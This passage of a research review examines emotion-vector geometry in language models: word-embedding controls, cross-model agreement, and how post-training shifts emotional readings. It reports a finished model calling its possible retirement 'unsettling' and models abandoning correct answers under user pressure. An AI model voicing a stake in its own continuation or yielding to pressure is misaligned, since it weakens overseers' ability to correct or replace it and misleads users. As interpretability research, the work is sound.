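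The same comments gave a ring in one study and a V in the other. This may be partly because Choi and Weber put neutral comments on the map, while Sun and colleagues used them only as a baseline. The list of emotions probably matters too. It includes relief and sadness but no words like "serene", "sleepy" or "bored", so few emotions fall in the lower part of Russell's circle. Hollowell looked for the V among Gemma 2's 171 vectors and found only a weak trace, with a correlation of 0.24 between how extreme an emotion's valence is and its position on the second component.

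#### Does the curve matter?

A V is a bent line, which is a problem for methods that represent each emotion as a straight direction. Choi and Weber measured how much the space bends by comparing ordinary distances with distances measured through chains of neighbouring emotions. On a bent line, the distance between the ends is longer when measured through neighbours, just as the walk around a bay is longer than the swim across it.

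Following the chains noticeably improved a one-dimensional map, but made little difference with two or more dimensions. Choi and Weber conclude that the spaces are "almost Euclidean", meaning that straight-line distances describe them well. This somewhat supports treating emotions as directions, although their models and method differ from Anthropic's.

### When the method changes and the model doesn't

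*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) treats twelve models identically, which makes them easier to compare. The models come from six families and range from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong ran the same short passages for 21 categories (20 emotions and neutral) through each model and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of categories.

Jeong ranked all 210 pairs of the 21 categories from most to least similar in each model, then correlated the models' rankings. Among the assistant versions of five of the families, the correlations averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between two generations of Llama.

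This comparison covers the whole arrangement, not just two axes. It doesn't involve human ratings, however, so it shows that the models resemble one another, not that they resemble people. All the models also processed the same passages, and every model is likely to produce similar activations for passages that share many words or events. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the texts.

Models that share this arrangement can still behave differently. When a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten cases and Llama 3.2 in two of ten, even though their rankings correlated at 0.81. This fits the earlier finding that an emotion's place on the map poorly predicts what its vector does.

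Gemma-3 1B was the exception. The rankings from its base version correlated at only about 0.2 with those from every other model, including its own assistant version. In that model, even unrelated sentences produce activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so the differences between emotions are tiny compared with what all activations share. Jeong treats the result as unreliable rather than as evidence of a different arrangement.

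Jeong then varied the method within the same model. In this part of the study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B generated text about each emotion instead of reading prepared passages. Changing eight settings together, including the number of samples and the layer, reduced the correlation between the old and new rankings to 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama, far below the correlations between different models.

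We would expect little agreement between the two versions, because one used 50 samples per emotion and the other seems to have used a single short one. A vector from one sample mostly reflects what happened in that sample. Jeong changed the settings together and so can't say which of them mattered most. Anthropic's method averages across 1,200 stories for each emotion, which should make it much less vulnerable to this problem.

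Storing each model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced the correlation between rankings to 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. Hollowell found almost no difference between 16 and 32 bits in Gemma 2, where the two versions of each vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998.

We shouldn't read much into differences between correlations from separate papers. Comparisons like Hollowell's, which keep the method fixed and change the model, are more informative.

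### Claude wrote the stories

One objection to Anthropic's study is that Claude wrote the stories and then read them. If Claude has habitual ways of writing about fear and recognises them when it reads, the vectors might reflect those habits and have little to do with how other writers or readers treat emotion.

Gemma 2, a model from another company, produced a very similar arrangement from stories written by Claude. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the arrangement depends on the same model writing and reading the stories.

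But both models were given stories written by Claude, so the arrangement found in Gemma could come from how Claude wrote them, for example from the stock gestures described earlier.

Other studies also answer this version of the question for valence. Van der Ben and colleagues found valence in all four of their combinations of reader and writer, none of which involved Claude. Sun and colleagues found it using comments written and labelled by people.

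The objection still has some merit for arousal. The two strongest results for a single component, 0.66 and 0.67, both come from stories Claude wrote, and van der Ben and colleagues have shown that the writer matters. But their story sets were over a hundred times smaller and their models were also smaller, so the writer may not be the main reason for the difference. Hollowell proposes the natural next step, having Gemma 2 read a full set of stories written by a different model or by people, with everything else unchanged.

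#### A test on ordinary text

Hollowell also checked whether the arrangement appears outside the stories. The test used 723 documents, taken from web text, books and chat logs, that strongly activated the vectors. Hollowell measured how strongly the activity of each pair of emotions was correlated from token to token. These correlations closely matched the cosine similarities between the vectors (r = 0.907).

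Some of this match is automatic. If u and v are two emotion vectors of length 1, and Σ is the matrix that describes how activations vary across tokens, the correlation between their readings is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

If activations varied equally in every direction, this would equal u · v, the cosine similarity between the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way would give similar readings on any text, even if neither had anything to do with emotion. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, so a match as high as 0.907 wasn't guaranteed. But without the same test on vectors for unrelated concepts, the match is weak evidence that the arrangement describes emotion in ordinary writing.

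### What the vectors peak on

In Gemma 2, 52.6% of the emotion vectors peak on a numeral, punctuation mark, blank space or function word. Numerals alone account for 21.1%.

The numerals appear because one of the sources is a set of chat logs in which placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace people's names. The most active token is often the digit in a placeholder, within a passage that does describe an emotion. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peak on the same digit in the same document.

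The rate was 66% for Hollowell's baseline of 200 random directions, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in that test. This gap would be nearly three standard errors if all the vectors were independent. They clearly aren't, because so many share a peak, so the evidence that emotion vectors do better than chance on this measure is weaker than that.

A vector's activation rarely peaks on the emotion's name. Across the twenty most activating documents for each vector, only 148 in total contained the name, and activation peaked on it in nine of those.

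The vectors may still capture the emotion even if they peak at commas and names. In earlier research on sentiment, models gathered information about a passage's tone at these tokens, and something similar may be happening here. To test this, Hollowell suggests removing the emotion directions only at those tokens. If the model then lost track of the passage's emotion, the peaks would be part of how it tracks emotion rather than noise.

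### Later Claude models

Anthropic also used emotion vectors on at least one later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, which describes the model and its testing, includes a welfare assessment. According to *Emotion Probes*, a set of online notes on the card, Anthropic again computed the vectors from synthetic stories. *Section 5*, from the same notes, lists three areas where readings from the vectors were used: questions about the model's own circumstances, its behaviour during deployment, and its preferences between tasks.

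These measurements show how active each emotion is in a given situation, but not whether pleasantness and intensity are still the main axes or whether the same emotions are close together. The earlier result that Mythos Preview's preferences followed arousal more consistently than valence gives some reason to wonder. A direct check would be to compute the principal components of the newer model's vectors and compare them with the same 45 ratings. If Anthropic used the same stories for both models, it could also compare the full tables of similarities, as Jeong did, to see how much the arrangement changes.

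## How much of the structure is already in the words?

Researchers computed all the emotion vectors described so far from texts whose vocabulary differs by emotion. Characters in sad stories cry, and those in angry stories slam doors. If averaging the words of each story gave the same arrangement of emotions, finding that arrangement inside Claude would reveal little about what Claude computes.

Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model "might uncover similar structure", but didn't test this. Two later analyses partly did. Hollowell looked for the arrangement in Gemma 2's table of word vectors. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether emotions can be distinguished using word vectors from outside any large language model.

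### Static word embeddings as a control

A static word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word, often 300 of them, which a program learns from the words that occur nearby in a large body of text. Here is an invented example with only two numbers per word, which count how often the word appears near "funeral" and near "party":

| Word | Near "funeral" | Near "party" |
|---|---|---|
| grief | 9 | 1 |
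| sorrow | 8 | 2 |
| joy | 1 | 9 |
| delight | 2 | 8 |

The cosine similarity is 0.99 between "grief" and "sorrow" but only 0.22 between "grief" and "joy". The pleasant and unpleasant words separate even though nobody labelled them. Real embeddings compress information about many thousands of neighbouring words.

Researchers represent a whole story by averaging the vectors of its words. The average doesn't depend on word order, so "Ann is calm but Ben is furious" and "Ben is calm but Ann is furious" get the same vector. Each word's vector is also the same in every context. In Barenholtz's example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

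These restrictions make static embeddings a good control. A language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but its layers then change that vector based on earlier tokens. Any structure in averaged static vectors can't depend on that later computation.

The control gives only a minimum for how much word associations can explain, because a richer record of them might explain more. Barenholtz shows this with place names. Averaged vectors for the words in a place's name explained about half the variation in latitude and longitude. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, explained 79%, and activations from Llama-2-7B explained about 90%. So when a language model does better than averaged word vectors, the gap may come from word associations that the averages miss rather than from understanding.

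### Emotion in older word vectors

Psychologists found emotional structure in word vectors ten years before Anthropic's study. In *The principals of meaning*, Hollis and Westbury (2016) computed the principal components for 12,344 English words, using vectors that Google had trained on news articles. They then compared each component with human ratings of the words and with simple properties such as word length.

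The fifth component matched valence (r = 0.50), with "splendid" and "magnificent" at one end and "harmful" at the other. The seventh matched dominance (r = 0.38), though it matched valence nearly as well (r = 0.33). No component qualified as arousal. The highest correlation with arousal was 0.27, for a component that mainly separated abstract words from concrete ones.

Fifth is a fairly high rank for valence here, because the list covered general vocabulary, including "rotor" and "mango". Words in general differ in how common, concrete and technical they are, and those differences took up several of the earlier components. Emotion words differ less in these ways, so valence can more easily rank near the top on a list of them.

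The test proposed earlier would look for dominance among Claude's later components. Finding it there would add to the resemblance with human ratings, but it wouldn't show that the model had computed anything beyond word statistics, since those alone can produce something like a dominance axis.

The weak result for arousal has at least two possible causes. One is that arousal is a small part of what people report about words in general. *Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018) cites studies from the 1950s in which valence accounted for 16 to 34% of the variation in people's judgments of word meaning, and arousal for 5 or 6%.

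People also agree less about arousal than about valence. Hollis and Westbury report that in the ratings by Warriner and colleagues, scores from one half of the raters correlated with scores from the other half at 0.91 for valence but only 0.69 for arousal. The correlations between men's and women's scores were 0.79 for valence and 0.52 for arousal. This disagreement limits how closely a vector can match the arousal ratings.

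#### Information without an axis

Arousal can be present in word vectors without having a component of its own. Hollis and Westbury found that 37 of the 300 components correlated reliably with arousal ratings, nearly all of them weakly. As Barenholtz notes, Hollis and other colleagues later predicted ratings of valence and arousal from such vectors.

A program can estimate the arousal of "livid" simply by averaging human arousal ratings for the words with the most similar vectors, such as "furious". Vankrunkelsven and colleagues review a comparison of several kinds of word vector, in which the best predictions made this way correlated with human ratings at 0.69 for valence and 0.48 for arousal.

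Sun and colleagues found that no single component captured arousal well in Llama, but a weighted combination of components did. Earlier work found a weaker version of this pattern in word vectors alone, without a neural network.

But text doesn't capture everything people know about these words. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues predicted ratings of 2,831 Dutch words from two sources: a record of which words occur together in text, and a survey in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for each cue word.

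| Rating | Predicted from text | Predicted from people's associations |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Dominance | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Concreteness | 0.87 | 0.87 |

People's associations did better than the text on all three emotional ratings but no better on concreteness, so the survey wasn't a better source for every rating. The text contained only 79 million words, far fewer than language models are usually trained on, and more text might close some of the gap.

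Arousal was also much easier to predict here than in the English comparison (0.73 against 0.48). The Dutch ratings came from 64 people per word instead of about 20 and were more consistent, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Gemma before its first layer

Hollowell's control applies the same idea to the arrangement of the 171 emotions. Gemma 2 27B stores a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, and Hollowell used these vectors to repeat the extraction without running the network.

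Hollowell replaced each story's activations with the table's vectors for the same tokens, and recomputed the neutral components from the table's vectors for the neutral dialogues. The other steps were the same as for layer 31, so the comparison isolates what the layers contribute.

| | Static vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component with human pleasure ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| The same, without the neutral step | 0.38 | 0.68 |
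| Second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| The same, without the neutral step | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Variance on the first two components | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Much of the arrangement is there before any layer runs. The table of similarities between all pairs of emotions, computed from the static vectors, scores 0.88 against the same table at layer 31. Because the similarities average close to zero, this score is nearly a correlation, and squaring it suggests that the static vectors account for roughly 78% of the pattern at layer 31.

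The ten families are also partly present in the static vectors. Clustering these vectors gives a grouping that agrees with the one from layer 31 at an adjusted Rand index of 0.48. Pairs of clustering runs at layer 31 agree with each other at 0.69 on average, with a low of 0.47.

#### What the layers add

The clearest gain is in valence. A linear fit to the first component explains about 23% of the variation in human pleasure ratings before the first layer and 52% at layer 31.

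The broad layout is present early, but later layers also change the neighbours of individual emotions more than you would expect from the 0.88. In the first twelve layers, where the overall score is about 0.89, on average only seven of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours are also among its ten nearest at layer 31.

Hollowell concludes that the network has to build arousal itself, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The arousal correlation appears to change the most, from 0.18 to 0.67, but this contrast with valence depends on the neutral step. Without that step, the layers raise both correlations by similar amounts, 0.30 for valence and 0.34 for arousal. With 45 words, a correlation of 0.18 also has a 95% interval of about −0.12 to 0.45, so the static vectors might capture a fair amount of arousal or none.

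The static vectors may also contain arousal along a component other than the second, as the older word vectors did. Hollowell found that from the first layer until layer 26, the component that best matches arousal is always the first or the third. Fitting several components to the arousal ratings at once would show whether the static vectors lack the information or contain it in other components. Until someone does this, it is safer to conclude that Gemma's layers make arousal prominent enough to get its own axis than that they create it from nothing.

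#### Whose knowledge is in the words?

Gemma learned its table of vectors along with its layers during pretraining, so the table reflects more than which words occur together. Repeating the test with separately trained word vectors would remove this complication.

A more important qualification is that Claude wrote each story to convey a particular emotion, so its word choices already reflect what it has learned about that emotion. Hollowell's control shows that recovering the arrangement from such stories takes little computation, but writing them may have taken a lot.

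Testing the emotion words on their own would avoid this problem, and Sofroniew and colleagues thought this might also work. Neither Hollowell nor Barenholtz tested the arrangement this way. The test would be easy, since it only requires looking up the 171 words in a published set of vectors, computing the principal components and comparing them with the same 45 human ratings.

### Does the naming ban work?

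As described earlier, Claude seems to have followed the ban on using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Smaller models break it more often. Barenholtz used texts that Ogunlana had generated with Qwen2.5-7B from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions and 100 topics. Only 807 of the 1,300 passed screening, and almost all the rejected texts named an emotion.

But a story can follow the rule and still reveal the emotion through its vocabulary. Barenholtz points to one of Anthropic's own sample stories for "desperate", in which a man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The word "desperate" never appears, but it is hard to tell that story without words for police, unemployment and separation, which tend to occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Each word is a weak clue, but averaging over the whole story combines them.

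To measure how much such clues reveal, Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each of the 709 usable stories and built a direction for each emotion with Anthropic's recipe. The test used 188 stories on 25 topics that had not been used to build the directions. Barenholtz also built a second set of directions from the emotion names alone, taking the static vector for each name and subtracting the average for the other eleven.

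The results use two measures. The first is AUC, which for "desperate" is the chance that a randomly chosen desperate story scores higher on the "desperate" direction than a randomly chosen story about another emotion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second is how often the correct emotion scores highest of the twelve.

| Word vectors | AUC, from stories | Correct, from stories | AUC, from names only | Correct, from names only |
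|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5% | 0.75 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.78 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 31.4% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8.3% | 0.50 | 8.3% |

A method that ignores word order and context therefore identifies the emotion in about half the stories, none of which name it. The emotion's name alone is enough to achieve much of this performance, though how much depends on the measure. It achieves 75 to 80% of the story directions' improvement over chance in AUC, but only 54 to 62% of their improvement in accuracy.

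These results weaken one of the earlier checks on Claude's vectors, which was that the "guilty" vector promotes the word "guilty" even though the stories about guilt never contain it. The static vector for "guilty" already links the word to the vocabulary of those stories to some extent. Claude may have made the connection by understanding what the characters did, but it could also have learned which words tend to appear near "guilty".

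#### Text that nobody wrote for the test

Stories written to avoid a word might contain unusually obvious substitutes for it, so Barenholtz also used the Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels that Sun and colleagues had studied. Word vectors separated these emotions with an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion name, a synonym or a related form, and removing them lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

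The ban keeps a vector from merely detecting the word "desperate", but the vector could still detect the vocabulary of desperate situations, which carries most of the signal.

#### How much better would a language model do?

Barenholtz did not run a language model on the 709 stories, so there is no direct comparison for emotion. The closest is a study of pain by Tagliabue and colleagues, which used sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Counting keywords separated the painful sentences from the controls with an AUC of at most 0.73. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and 25 language models reached 0.91 to 1.00.

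The comparison somewhat favored the models, because their scores came from the best of many layers. But every model separated pain from intense pleasant experiences, which word vectors could barely do (AUC 0.66 to 0.71). If emotion works similarly, static vectors would recover much of what a language model does on easy cases but do worse where different feelings share a vocabulary.

### Which claims does the control weaken?

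Barenholtz's evidence about Claude is indirect. The stories came from Qwen, a much smaller model, and covered only 12 emotions, which are easier to tell apart than all 171. Word vectors might do better or worse on Claude's stories, depending on how formulaic its writing is compared with Qwen's.

A program could also sort stories by emotion without its emotion vectors being arranged as people arrange emotions. If the vectors for joy, contentment and grief were all equally far apart, for example, the program could still sort stories about them perfectly, but joy would be no closer to contentment than to grief, and there would be no valence axis. Barenholtz did not compare the arrangement of the emotions with human ratings, so the evidence that word vectors contain a human-like arrangement comes mainly from Hollowell.

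Together, though, the two controls undercut any argument that a human-like arrangement shows a special capacity for processing emotion, because close neighbours, rough families and a moderate valence axis all appear without any processing of context. Averaged word vectors also work on new topics and despite the naming ban, which weakens the argument that Claude's vectors must represent something more abstract than vocabulary because they do the same.

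Claude's main axes correlate with human ratings regardless of where their structure came from. Gemma's layers also improve the match considerably, so the words don't account for all of the resemblance.

#### Numbers and word order

Averaged word vectors can't explain the dosage results. If a message has n words and one of them changes from a to b, the average moves by

(v_b − v_a) / n

where v_a and v_b are the vectors for the two words. The other words don't appear in this formula. Changing 1,000 to 8,000 therefore shifts the average in the same direction whether the number refers to milligrams of a painkiller or steps on a morning walk. To become more "terrified" at the painkiller but not at the walk, a system has to combine the number with what it measures, as Claude appears to do.

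The same limitation applies to negation, because adding "not" has the same effect on the total wherever it appears. It also applies to any message in which two people feel different things, as with Ann and Ben.

These cases show that Claude's emotion vectors depend on context, but not what kind of computation makes them do so. Barenholtz accepts that language models do better than static vectors, but leaves open whether they do so through a more sophisticated record of word associations or something of a different kind.

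#### Steering

The steering results also stand, because a list of word vectors has no behaviour to change. Barenholtz says the control does not test these results, and he thinks they and the dosage scenarios are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

However, as the refusal words in Llama suggested, steering doesn't settle whether a vector represents a concept or a vocabulary. A variation on Hollowell's control could test this. Gemma's static vectors have the same number of entries as its activations, so researchers could build a "desperate" vector from those static vectors alone and use it to steer an assistant version of the model. If it changed the model's choices as much as the vector from layer 31, vocabulary would be enough to explain the effect. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model can represent the same concept in different directions at different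 layers.

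## Does the structure come from pretraining or later training?

Gemma 2 27B learned its word vectors and layers in pretraining, so at least one model acquired a human-like arrangement of emotions without being trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did go through post-training, which could have changed which emotions lie close together in its representations, or which of those representations are active when it speaks as the Assistant. Post-training could, for example, make the Assistant gloomier without changing how the emotions are arranged.

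The evidence so far suggests that most of the structure comes from pretraining and that post-training mainly changes how the assistant uses it. For Claude, however, researchers have measured only how the assistant uses the structure.

### Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base version of Sonnet 4.5 and to the finished model. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally challenging, such as a message from a user who has stopped talking to most people because the AI understands them better. At the colon before each reply, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the activation and each emotion vector, which gave each model a profile of readings across the emotions.

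The base and finished models' profiles correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the challenging ones. The base model's readings therefore account for about 69% of the variation in the finished model's readings on neutral prompts (0.83 squared), but only about 45% on challenging ones.

The researchers then subtracted the base model's readings from the finished model's to see what post-training had changed. The changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts but followed nearly the same pattern on both sets (r = 0.90). Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and lowered them for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". Overall, the readings moved towards the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the circumplex. Since "spiteful" fell along with "playful", the researchers suggest that training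 pushed the Assistant away from both flattery and defensive hostility.

In one test, the base model and the finished model were each asked how they feel about the possibility that Anthropic will stop serving them, as it has with earlier models. The base model replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down and "would accept that decision". The finished model replied that, if it has something like continuous experience, "there's something unsettling about obsolescence". The "docile" vector was highly active in both versions. After post-training, "brooding" became strongly active, while "cheerful" and "self-confident" dropped sharply.

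The base model's reply also shows the influence of AI assistants. It described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be helpful, harmless and honest, although it had not yet been trained for that role. Its pretraining text presumably included descriptions of Claude or conversations with similar assistants. Some of what looks like the base model's own emotional profile may therefore come from text about AI or text written by earlier assistants.

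The two versions also had similar preferences among the 64 activities described earlier. The main exception was misaligned and unsafe tasks, which the finished model consistently preferred less.

#### What a constant shift would look like

The 0.90 correlation is what we would expect if post-training added roughly the same thing to the activation whatever the prompt. Suppose the base model's activation on prompt p is a(p), and post-training changes it to a(p) + δ, where δ is the same for every prompt. The reading on emotion vector v then changes by

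v · (a(p) + δ) − v · a(p) = v · δ

The prompt has dropped out, so the changes would correlate perfectly between neutral and challenging prompts. (Sofroniew and colleagues used cosine similarity, which also depends on the activation's length, so this holds only approximately for their readings.)

A constant shift fits their interpretation that training moved the Assistant's general tone instead of teaching it special reactions to difficult situations. But part of the shift may have little to do with emotion. The colon after "Assistant" is punctuation in a transcript to a base model, but after post-training it marks the point where the model must begin a reply in Claude's style. Anything this adds to the activation will also change the readings on some emotion vectors.

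### Using one set of vectors for two models

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors for both versions of the model. They assumed the vectors keep their meaning through post-training and did not measure whether the directions had changed. They consider the assumption reasonable because their results fit it and Anthropic had earlier found the model's representations to be stable across post-training.

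A simplified example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the base model represents joy along (1, 0) and the finished model represents it along (0.8, 0.6). A text with joy of strength 10 has the activation (10, 0) in the base model and (8, 6) in the finished one. If we measure both with the finished model's vector, we get

base: 10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 8

finished: 8 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 10

Joy seems to have risen by a quarter, but only its direction has changed.

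The high correlations make it unlikely that the directions changed completely, because the old vectors would then give mostly meaningless readings in one of the models, but smaller changes are still possible. More importantly, applying a fixed set of vectors to both models can't show whether the base model arranges its emotions in the same way, since the arrangement comes from the vectors themselves.

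Comparing Claude with Hollowell's replication in base Gemma 2 27B can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two models also differ in developer and pretraining. Researchers need to extract the vectors separately from the base and assistant versions of one model. Anthropic could do this for Sonnet 4.5 by running its existing stories through the base version.

### Extracting the vectors twice

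That experiment now exists for Gemma 2. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extracted all 171 vectors from the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes: 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All six models read the same 205,200 stories. These are the correlations of the first two components with human ratings of the 45 shared words:

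| Size | Valence, base | Valence, assistant | Arousal, base | Arousal, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 27B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Both axes are present before and after post-training at every size. The similarities between all pairs of emotions also hardly change. Hollowell compared the tables of these similarities between base and assistant versions, and between models of different sizes. Every comparison scored above 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Gemma's static word vectors. Resampling the stories within one model gave slightly higher scores, usually at least 0.9976, so post-training made a real but very small difference.

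Before collecting these data, Hollowell predicted that post-training would raise both correlations, and set 0.15 as the smallest change that would count. On average, the valence correlation rose by 0.06 and the arousal correlation fell by 0.08. Neither change reached the threshold, but each went in the same direction at all three sizes. Hollowell notes that the threshold was stricter than necessary because it did not account for the use of the same 45 words to score both versions. In a later analysis that did, both average changes were reliably different from zero for those words.

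The fall in arousal needs particular caution because, in the 2B base model, the arousal correlation rises from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18, a bigger change than post-training made at any model size.

#### The emotions that moved

Hollowell aligned the two main axes of each base model with those of its assistant version and measured how far each emotion had shifted. "Regretful" was among the five emotions that moved furthest at all three model sizes, and "guilty" was among the top six. Hollowell also tested whether post-training particularly affects moral emotions such as guilt and shame, but found no clear effect. The test included only seven such words, so it could easily have missed an effect.

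Hollowell also made Anthropic's kind of comparison, applying one set of vectors to both versions as they processed neutral dialogues. The readings correlated at more than 0.99 at every size, but much of the agreement came from each model's average activation, which contributes to every reading. After Hollowell subtracted that average, the correlations were 0.83 at 2B, −0.12 at 9B and 0.95 at 27B. The 9B result shows that two versions of a model can have almost identical maps without their readings varying in the same way. It also suggests that the 0.83 and 0.67 for Claude might change after the same correction.

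Post-training shifted the two companies' models in different directions. In the largest Gemma, it lowered "reflective", "nostalgic" and "guilty" and raised "resigned", "indifferent" and "nervous", whereas in Claude it raised "reflective". The prompts and the positions of the readings also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it doesn't suggest that post-training makes every assistant more brooding.

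An important limitation of Hollowell's study is that the assistant versions read the stories as plain text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The results therefore show only that post-training left the map almost intact when the model reads fiction. The map could still change when the model is replying to someone as the Assistant.

#### Other pairs of models

Jeong's comparison of small models supports the same conclusion. In five of the six families, the similarities between emotions had almost the same ranking in the base and assistant versions, with correlations of at least 0.92 and as high as 0.985 in Mistral 7B. The two versions of a model thus resemble each other at least as closely as the assistant versions of different families do.

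The exception was Gemma-3 1B, where post-training seemed to reorganise the representations of emotions. Jeong concludes that post-training restructures only representations that are not yet well organised. One model is weak evidence for this, especially since the figures for its base version are unreliable, as explained earlier.

Base models can also recognise emotional situations described without emotion words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes in which only events and behaviour convey the emotion, such as a table set for two beside a small urn. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones in all six models tested, three of them base models. This ability therefore doesn't require post-training, though the test can't show whether post-training improves it, because the base models already scored perfectly.

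### How later training can use an existing axis

If post-training leaves the structure of the emotion representations mostly unchanged, it must still change the assistant's behaviour somehow. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied one way this might happen, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded choices more likely.

Their main model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to navigate a maze. At each step it read which symbols lay to the north, east, south and west, and answered with a direction. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a penalty, and a third marked ordinary path tiles, which carried a tiny penalty per step. The researchers chose emojis without pleasant or unpleasant associations, and got the same effects when they swapped which one earned the reward.

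After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over attempts that ended on the rewarded tile and subtracted the average for the other attempts. They did the same for the penalised tile. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the researchers treated them as the ends of one axis.

This axis affected behaviour unrelated to mazes. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that steering towards the penalty end made the model refuse and backtrack more often, produce more negative words and report less confidence in its answers. Steering the other way had the opposite effect. The axis also tracked whether the model was answering maths problems correctly.

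#### Does the axis match valence?

Han and colleagues report a close fit between their axis and the valence of emotion vectors (R² = 0.948). Yet Williams points out that the cosine similarity between the axis and the first component of the emotion vectors is only 0.12. These figures sound contradictory but can both be true. If w is the reward axis and u is the valence component, both with length 1, then

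w = 0.12u + r

where r is the part of w at right angles to u. An emotion vector v scores

v · w = 0.12 (v · u) + v · r

If emotions hardly differ along r, the last term is almost the same for all of them, so the axis ranks them by pleasantness. It can therefore sort emotions well even though only 0.12² ≈ 1.4% of its squared length lies along the valence component.

Han and colleagues interpret the axis as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, which they call "functional welfare". Williams thinks it is also compatible with several simpler interpretations, including a judgment about whether a goal has been met. When the axis appeared matters more for explaining the map's origin than which interpretation is correct.

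#### Before the maze

The same vectors had the same steering effects on models that had never been trained on the maze. The conference version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, therefore argues that the training did not create the axis. Before maze training, the model's vectors for the rewarded and penalised tiles did not fall on opposite sides of the valence component. Training linked the two tiles to opposite ends of a direction that the model already had.

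Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been post-trained as an assistant, so finding the axis before the maze doesn't by itself show that it came from pretraining. The researchers also found the effects in models with only pretraining, which is stronger evidence.

The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Reward may therefore have no special link to the axis. Learning which choices count as good, by either method, could be enough to produce the effects.

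Training an assistant with reinforcement learning may strengthen or weaken the links between situations and emotion representations. In transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's reinforcement learning, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "panicked" vector was active when an interface was stuck or data seemed contradictory, and that the "angry" vector was active when the model refused harmful requests. They did not test whether rewards had changed those links.

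### Similar base models, different assistants

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, show that assistants can differ widely in their emotional behaviour. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. When the rejections continued for eight turns, over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations scored 5 or more. The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

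To find out when the difference arises, the researchers compared base and assistant versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo, an open model family. Base models don't reliably reply to chat messages, so the researchers gave each model the opening of a reply to continue. They took the openings from twenty of Gemma's frustrated replies, which Claude paraphrased to reduce any advantage from Gemma's own style. Some openings stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others stopped where the emotional language began.

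The base models behaved broadly alike, and none had an average frustration score above 1.5 on the number puzzles. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. Starting from the neutral openings, Gemma's assistant version showed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and 0% for the Qwen and OLMo assistants.

The percentages are small, and the neutral openings came from only ten puzzle replies, so the size of the gap between 6% and 2% is uncertain. The base models also differed. On ordinary text questions, 14% of base OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. But OLMo started with the highest rate and still became calmer than Gemma after post-training, which is hard to explain if the base models determined the outcome.

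The behaviour was also easy to change. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs of replies to train Gemma to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones, and the share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. Measurements inside the model suggested that the training had reduced its internal representations of negative emotion as well as the emotional language. Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have reorganised all of Gemma's emotion representations, but the researchers didn't test this because they measured only how active the representations were.

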